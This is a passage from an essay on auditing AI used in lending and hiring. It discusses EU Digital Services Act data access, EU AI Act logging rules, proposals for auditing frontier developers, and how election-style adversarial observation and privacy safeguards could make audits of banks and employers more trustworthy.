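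Even large services may not provide what an outcome-based audit needs. In *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act*, notes on a conference talk by Katrin Weller, Bruns (2026) calls the access rules helpful but imperfect and their benefits so far somewhat unclear. The rules are meant for research into broad risks to society. Such research might show, for example, that a service spreads false medical claims without establishing how often its answers to patients are right. Researchers also need a way to check that the data a company gives them is complete.

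### Logs under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act comes closer to the bank's case because it regulates particular uses of AI, regardless of how many users a system has. It classes systems that assess people's creditworthiness, and many hiring tools, as high-risk. These systems must automatically record events while they operate. The provider and the organization using the system must each keep the logs they control, generally for at least six months, and regulators can demand them. A provider that learns its system breaks the rules must correct, withdraw, disable or recall it.

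These duties also apply to high-risk systems built on open-weight models. A lender that downloads a model and builds its own loan system becomes the provider of that system, so a regulator can hold the lender responsible for repairs even though the original developer can't reach the lender's copy. This is a sensible way to handle scattered copies, but regulators still have to find the lenders. Responsibility for the model itself is less clear. Tse and colleagues say that someone who significantly changes a general-purpose model can become its provider under EU rules, but they consider it unsettled who is responsible when people alter open-weight models to cause harm.

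Logs are only part of an outcome record, since they don't show whether the scanner read the pay slip correctly. Six months is also much too short to learn whether most borrowers will repay. Banks have to keep their logs with the other records that financial law requires, so those logs may last longer, but other organizations could delete theirs before anyone discovers a mistake.

Nobody knows yet how well the logging rules will work, because the EU has postponed them. The duties for systems such as loan and hiring tools now start on December 2, 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products start on August 2, 2028. Until the first date, the act doesn't oblige a bank to keep these logs.

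### Proposals for auditing frontier developers

Other proposals would send auditors to the companies that build the most capable models. AVERI, an institute that promotes outside audits of AI companies, published *Frontier AI Auditing* in January 2026. The paper proposes giving auditors extensive but secure access to confidential information to check a developer's safety and security claims. The audits would have four levels of assurance, from a time-limited examination of particular systems to continuous checks that should work even if the company tries to deceive the auditors.

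Tse and colleagues ask for access to the weights and internal states of open-weight models before release. Auditors would retrain a model to find the most dangerous things a skilled user could make it do, because the developer's safeguards may not work once people can alter the weights. They call for the most intensive evaluation, including outside audits, when an open-weight model would be more capable than the best closed ones.

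Toh and Jain would go further and not allow the most capable models to be downloaded. Only vetted organizations could use them, and the operator would record who they were and what they did. An independent body would decide how much access each model allowed and audit the developer's evidence of safety. The records would be in one place, and a model could still be corrected everywhere it was used. But outsiders would lose the permanent copy that lets them test a model without permission, and they would have to rely on the independent body to use its access well.

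These proposals mostly concern how a model behaves and how its developer manages risk. They are important for dangers that should be found before a model is in use, such as help with a biological weapon. They would do much less for the lenders' customers, because an auditor would still need each lender's documents to tell which rejections were wrong. Audits of developers and audits of lenders therefore can't replace each other.

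### Who watches the auditors

Election officials usually run their own audits, so the audits aren't independent in the ordinary sense. The public has reason to trust them because representatives of rival parties can watch the dice, the ballots and the tally, and each side wants to catch mistakes that favor the other.

Under Local Law 144, by contrast, the employer or the tool's maker typically hires the auditor, and nobody with an opposing interest takes part. Three firms produced 56 percent of the reports that Gerchick and colleagues found. One auditor stated whether a tool had "passed", sometimes without demographic data for the vast majority of applicants. The researchers found no published audit in which that auditor had failed a tool in any respect. An auditor that depends on clients for its income has little reason to look for bad news and could choose whichever data gave the best result,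 though these findings don't prove that this auditor was biased.

A bank could also invite its opponents to take part in the audit. A consumer group could watch the draw of loan files, choose some of the reviewers and check that the auditors counted every missing file as an error. A regulator could choose the auditor and collect the fee from the bank, so that the auditor would not have to please the bank.

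Privacy makes this harder than in an election. A ballot normally carries no name, so observers can look at it without learning who cast it. A loan file may contain an applicant's salary, debts and medical expenses, which could identify the applicant even with the name removed. Observers could watch the draw and see the number of errors, but only a few reviewers bound by confidentiality should read the documents. To reduce the need to trust them, the bank and the consumer group could each appoint one reviewer and have both read every selected file.

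Audits for discrimination also need information that applicants may not want to give. Someone who fears racial bias has a good reason not to tell an employer their race, but if many people decline, auditors can't measure the bias. The loan audit counted missing files against the bank, but it would be unfair to count missing answers against an employer if the applicants had chosen not to give them. A separate organization could collect the information, match it to the decisions and give the employer only the totals. Election auditors don't have this problem, because they can check who won without knowing anything about the voters.

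Privacy is one of the best reasons for a bank to run an open-weight model itself, since customers' files never have to leave the bank. But then no outside host has a second record of the requests that an auditor could compare with the bank's list. That makes the applicants' own receipts more important, along with sealed commitments that the bank files with someone else.
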